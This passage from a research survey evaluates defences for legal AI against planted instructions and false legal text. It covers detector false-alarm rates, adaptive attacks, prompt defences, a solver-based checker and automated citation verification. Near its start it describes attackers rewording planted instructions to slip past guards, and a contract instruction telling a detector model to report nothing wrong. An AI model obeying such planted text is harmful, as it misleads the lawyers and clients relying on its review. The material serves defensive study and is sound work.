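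Suppose a company screens 1,000 contracts, 5 of which contain planted instructions. It uses PIGuard with a 1% false positive rate and the 31.3% catch rate from the public contracts. On average, the guard will flag about 10 of the 995 harmless contracts and catch about 1.6 of the 5 attacks. About one in seven flagged contracts will contain an attack, and there is a 15% chance that the guard will miss all 5.

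The next table applies other results to the same 1,000 contracts. Fractions are averages over many such batches.

| Detector | False alarms | Attacks caught, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, rates from public contracts | 10 | 1.6 |
| PIGuard, rates from private contracts | 10 | 0.2 |
| Five-pattern search (catch rate estimated at 22%) | 3 | 1.1 |
| Haiku with 95% confidence | 5 | 4.2 |
| Haiku, then Opus | 0 | 4.5 |

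If the five contracts contained false claims of scope or authority instead of instructions, PIGuard would catch none of them and still raise about 10 false alarms.

These calculations assume that both rates count whole contracts. The catch rate does, because 31.3% is 169 of the 540 contracts with planted instructions. The 1% very probably does too, although Heimann and colleagues do not state the unit. The difference matters because a guard has a separate chance of raising a false alarm on every piece. If the rate per piece is p and a contract has N pieces, the rate per contract is

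1 − (1 − p)^N

provided that errors on different pieces are independent. With 13 pieces and a 1% rate per piece, the rate per contract is 12%, which would mean about 120 false alarms in the example instead of 10. *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, which describes another detector, gives a more extreme case. That detector divides a 2,000-word document into 402 windows, so a 1% rate per window would lead it to flag 98% of harmless documents, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates. A buyer should ask vendors which unit their rate uses and how long the test documents were.

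The example's rate of 5 tampered contracts in 1,000 is invented. If tampering is rarer, there will be fewer real alarms but still about 10 false ones. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer instead of blocking the contract, but they warn that lawyers will learn to ignore the alerts if false alarms are frequent. They also point out that parties with long or heavily formatted contracts may get more false alarms and worse service.

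### Attackers who know which detector is in place

Heimann and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, but they had GPT-6 Astra Light write 48 new attacks, each with a matching harmless instruction, for four review questions they had not used before. They gave the model neither the original attacks nor the detection prompt, so this tested only unfamiliar wording. As a check, they also had the model write blunt commands in textbook language, and six of the eleven guards missed even these.

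Liu also used only fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Biswas tried an adaptive attack, in which a program without access to the guards' internal workings rewrote instructions as innocent-looking prose. The guards missed nearly all of the rewritten instructions, some of which still worked on the models they targeted.

A prompted detector can also be attacked, because it is itself a language model reading text that an attacker wrote. An instruction in the contract could tell it to report that nothing is wrong. In the two-stage version, an attacker only has to mislead Haiku, because Opus never receives a contract that Haiku has passed. Heimann and colleagues have published their detection prompt, which makes such an attack easier to design but also lets a firm test the prompt on its own system before relying on the 90% catch rate.

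## Prompting the model to resist and checking the law it cites

Some misleading text will get past any screening. An operator can still word the prompt to help the model resist it, or check the law cited in the finished answer. Changing the prompt is easy, but in tests the gains have been small or inconsistent. Citation checks work well against invented law but poorly against real law that does not apply.

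### Three changes to the prompt

Hu and colleagues tested each of three defences on four models against one of their stronger attacks, which added the statutory elements of a wrong crime to the case facts. The defences were supplying the closest true provision, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and showing the model two example cases.

The true provision reduced the loss of accuracy for most of the models, while step-by-step reasoning barely changed it. The examples helped Baichuan2 a great deal and harmed Farui, the only legal model:

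| | Baichuan2 | Farui |
|---|---|---|
| PDR with no defence | 31.3% | 12.1% |
| PDR with two example cases | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Change in clean accuracy needed for the examples to make no difference | −29% | +21% |

The last row is a calculation, because Hu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy under each defence, and a model can have a low PDR and still be inaccurate. Suppose Baichuan2 answers 80% of questions correctly with no attack. With a PDR of 31.3%, its accuracy under attack is 55%. If the examples do not affect its clean accuracy, a PDR of 3.2% means 77% under attack. But if they cut its clean accuracy to 50%, the same PDR means 48%, which is worse than having no defence. The examples therefore improved Baichuan2's accuracy under attack unless they caused a relative drop of more than 29% in its clean accuracy.

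Farui's result is clearer, because the examples made it less accurate under attack whatever they did to its clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 85%, and it scored about 75% under attack with no defence. With the examples, its PDR was 27.3%, so it would have scored only about 73% under attack even if its clean accuracy had risen to 100%.

The paper's summary of the three defences does not match every figure in its table, so the results for individual models are a better guide than any overall ranking. A firm that wants to add examples to its prompts should measure its own model's accuracy both with and without attacks.

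The benefit of the true provision is also hard to interpret, because correct law raised accuracy even without an attack, and part of the gain may come from making the questions easier. A real system would have to search for the provision, possibly using the same altered facts that mislead the model. The inserted elements can also read like new findings about the defendant, so a defence that restores the original answer may partly teach the model to ignore facts.

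### The same ideas on a newer model

Chen and colleagues tested similar prompts on GPT-5.2 in May 2026. Their step-by-step prompt told the model to identify the rule, match the facts to its elements, eliminate alternatives that did not apply, and then answer. Another prompt gave worked examples. They compared both with LexGuard, their own system, which uses a logic program to check the model's legal conclusions.

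LexGuard first has a language model translate statutes into formal conditions. Two more models then read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer. Each lists facts, links every fact to a passage in the case, and proposes articles that might apply. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, discards any article whose conditions the facts do not meet. If the two sides' facts conflict, the system goes back to the text. In the conveyor-belt case, a solver would reject arson if the recorded facts showed carelessness and the formal rule required intent, even if someone had inserted a judge's opinion in favour of arson.

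The table shows results under attacks that should not have changed the applicable articles. The third column is calculated from the first two.

| System | Right answers lost | Right before and after the attack | Right before the attack (calculated) | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 56% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 54% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| With examples | 54% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
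| LexGuard | 50% | 15.7% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

Dividing the share of cases that were right both times by the share of right answers that survived gives the share that were right the first time. For GPT-5.2 alone, this is 0.82% ÷ 43.75%, or about 1.9%, so the model had almost no right answers to lose. The unrounded loss rates for the first three rows equal 9/16, 13/24 and 15/28, which suggests that each is based on very few cases. Differences of two or three points between them are therefore not meaningful.

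LexGuard kept far more correct answers than GPT-5.2, mainly because it started with far more. It still lost half of its correct answers. Its answers stayed the same more often than GPT-5.2's, but three-quarters changed in some way.

In a separate test, the systems had to choose between easily confused articles. GPT-5.2 alone selected exactly the right ones in 59% of the relevant cases, compared with 56% with step-by-step reasoning, 63% with examples and 89% with LexGuard. Examples made the model less likely to omit a correct article but slightly more likely to add a wrong one. LexGuard may not have been tested on the same cases as GPT-5.2 alone, because its percentages fit a sample of 62, while those for GPT-5.2 alone fit a sample of 391.

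The solver appears to be the most useful part of LexGuard. In tests without an attack, removing it lowered the F1 score for offence-specific articles from 79% to 61%, below the 70% that GPT-5.2 achieved alone. But the solver can only use the facts it receives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in extracting facts carry through the whole system, and a planted statement about the defendant's intent could carry through in the same way. LexGuard also covers only statutes, not case law or deliberately vague standards. Each case takes about 107 seconds and costs 8 cents.

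### Warnings and permission to decline

A prompt can also warn the model that its sources may be wrong. Molfetta and colleagues used such a warning, but it was not enough to protect models from altered EU law. Its effect is unknown because they did not test the models without it.

Molfetta and colleagues also suggest that models defer less when asked to pick the wrong options instead of the right one. The scores they cite for this come from ordinary exam questions with no altered text, so the idea still needs to be tested under attack.

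Another option is to tell the model to admit when it does not know. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested this on questions that required models to name relevant US cases from memory. A citation counted as correct only if the court had cited it in the original opinion, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. None of the 21 models scored above 7 out of 100, and when they failed, they nearly always named specific cases instead of expressing doubt.

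The researchers then told three open models not to guess and to say when they could not verify a citation. The table shows how often a failed answer still gave a specific citation.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt allowing the model to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |

Two of the three models declined noticeably more often, but correct citations remained close to zero for all three. Since there were almost no right answers to begin with, the test cannot show how many such a prompt might suppress. The test also included no false text, and a model that declines when it has no source might still answer after reading a convincing false one.

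Training a model to resist might work better than prompting it. Molfetta and colleagues recommend training that penalises unsupported agreement, and Chen, Yin and Zhou chose open models partly so that later training could target misleading citations. Neither group trained a model this way. The best related evidence is the test of two small Qwen models, in which general assistant training improved resistance to asserted answers.

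### Checking a citation step by step

Checking the output does not depend on the model resisting anything. The answer has to name its authority precisely enough for someone to find it. Liu and colleagues explain the parts of a US case citation using *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). This gives the parties, the volume and series of law reports, the first page of the decision, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. A full check asks four questions:

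1. **Does the source exist?** The checker looks up volume 997, page 762, and confirms that the case there is *Aves v. Shah*, from the right court and year. Looking up only the name or only the number is not enough. In one Pennsylvania case, a lawyer's filing combined the name of one case with the database number of another.
2. **Does it say this?** The checker opens page 767, compares any quotation word for word, and reads enough of the decision to see what the court held. Another filing cited a real decision for a rule about proving defamatory words, which the decision did not discuss.
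3. **Is it in force?** The checker looks for later decisions that overruled the case or, for a statute, finds the official version for the relevant date. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Its test for abortion restrictions once controlled federal constitutional challenges, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs*.
4. **Does it govern here?** The checker compares the rule's conditions with the parties, place, date and stage of the case, and considers whether the source binds this court. The 30-day appeal rule passes the first three steps but fails this one when a federal agency is a party.

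Each step needs more information than the last. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can find invented cases and mismatched names, but checking quotations and holdings requires the text of the opinion. The third step needs a record of how later courts treated the case, which CourtListener, the free US database used in their tests, does not provide. The fourth needs legal judgment and the facts of the user's case.

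The checker should also use a source the attacker could not have changed. If it compares an answer with the same poisoned collection that misled the model, it can only confirm the error, as happened in He's test on building regulations.

### How well automatic checkers perform

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 1,300 short passages to test the first two steps. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements that older language models had generated about what a case had held, and the researchers checked these statements by hand.

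The checkers were language models that could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions. The table shows the share of each kind of error they found in the 390 test passages.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 19% | 53% | 4% |
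| Altered quotation | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 60% | 83% | 66% |

These checkers are good at finding invented cases but less reliable at finding misstated holdings. Misstated holdings matter most for knowledge injection because the case is real and only the rule attributed to it is false. In one passage, a court treated parole commissioners as subject to a civil-rights law when they acted under a particular statute. The altered version replaced the statute with the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but nothing in the citation itself looks wrong.

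Even the 83% may overstate how well GPT-5 detects such edits. Of the 416 misstated holdings in the full dataset, about 258 came from the older models' statements rather than from deliberate changes to a brief. In that part, 86% of the statements were wrong, so a checker that tends to label statements wrong would do well. Separate results for the two kinds of error would show how well the checkers find a small change in an otherwise accurate document.

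The checkers did poorly on page numbers partly because about 20% of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Missing cases also caused false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test passages that a CourtListener lookup could not find, Gemini wrongly flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. When a lookup finds nothing, the checker should therefore search again before anyone is accused of inventing the case.

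GPT-5 found 84% of all errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. The difference in false alarms would matter more in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. In a brief with 100 citations, two of them wrong, GPT-5 would raise about 40 false alarms and Claude Code about 6, if each kept its dataset rate of false alarms per correct citation. These estimates are rough because a checker can flag the name, quotation and holding of one citation separately.

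Long documents pose a further problem. GPT-5 needed about 15 steps per passage, even though the test passages had a median of two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of passages, sometimes after repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

*LegalCiteBench* reports seemingly better results, with models scoring 67 to 96 out of 100 when asked whether a given case was the right authority and, if not, to supply the correct one. But the measure probably reflects something other than skill at checking law, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a very small model, scored 91 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. The models also worked from memory, so their scores provide little evidence about how well a checker would do if it could read the source.

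### Whether the authority supports the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluations of legal AI should check whether the law justifies each important claim. They call this legal warrant, a relation between the claim, the authority and the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current, and have the status the answer gives it. For example, a dissent can support an argument for changing the law, but not a statement that the law has already changed.

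They would apply this test to any claim that could change what the user does, such as a deadline, a right or a choice of court. When support is incomplete, the system should adjust its response, for example by giving a narrower answer, asking for a missing fact, correcting a false premise, or declining one point without refusing the whole question.

To try out the scoring, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions: a confident one based on the usual rule, a broad refusal, and a carefully limited one. All six confident answers passed the checks for a real source and a relevant topic, but only the 30-day answer for an appeal against a private company was warranted. The refusals made no false claims, but all six failed as responses because they withheld useful information.

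The authors designed these answers to separate the measures, so five failures out of six is not an estimate of how often real systems fail. They acknowledge this and propose a larger test on real outputs. They also say that scoring for warrant would be less urgent if it rarely changed how systems are ranked or diagnosed.

One serious objection is the amount of expert time required. They estimate 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions, and warn that hard questions could take longer. A language model could do some of the labelling, but it might make the same mistakes as the system under test, so they want experts to confirm the labels for high-risk claims. Another objection is that lawyers often disagree about the law. The proposed solution is for evaluators to record the disagreement and give credit to answers that report it.

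The argument persuasively explains what a complete check requires. Such a check is vulnerable to knowledge injection through the context, because a checker that accepts a planted false fact can approve the wrong rule as fully warranted.

### Which insertions a citation check can catch

The next table assumes that the checker has reliable official sources and that the model has accepted the inserted text.

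| Inserted text | Exists? | Says this? | In force? | Governs here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case or section | No | – | – | – |
| Real section with a changed figure | Yes | No | – | – |
| Repealed section presented as current | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Real provision on the wrong crime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but only legal analysis shows it |
| False fact about the case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appears to |
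| Irrelevant opinion on the outcome | Depends on what the answer cites | Depends | Depends | Depends |

Citation checks help most in the first three rows. They can catch invented amendments and altered EU regulations, provided the official source is complete and up to date.

A real provision that doesn't apply to the case is much harder to detect. Suppose a model reads the inserted law on arson and wrongly charges the factory worker with arson. The provision exists and is in force, and the model quotes it accurately. To find the error, the checker must compare the elements of arson with the facts, which is the task the model has just failed. A second language model may fail too, especially if it reads the same misleading prompt. Giving the checker only the case facts, the proposed charge and the official text would at least remove the influence of the inserted provision.

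An irrelevant opinion in the prompt may influence the answer without appearing in it. A model swayed by "a judge thinks this is arson" can accurately cite the arson provision without mentioning the opinion. Running the question again without the opinion would reveal its effect, but someone first has to suspect the opinion.

Detecting false facts requires evidence from outside the legal sources. For instance, a court's record could show that the opponent in an appeal is a federal agency, not a private contractor. The model's answer must state the facts its legal conclusion depends on and the document each came from, so that a reviewer can check those few facts without rereading the whole file. If the only evidence for a decisive fact is a statement by the opposing party, checking citations cannot establish whether it is true.
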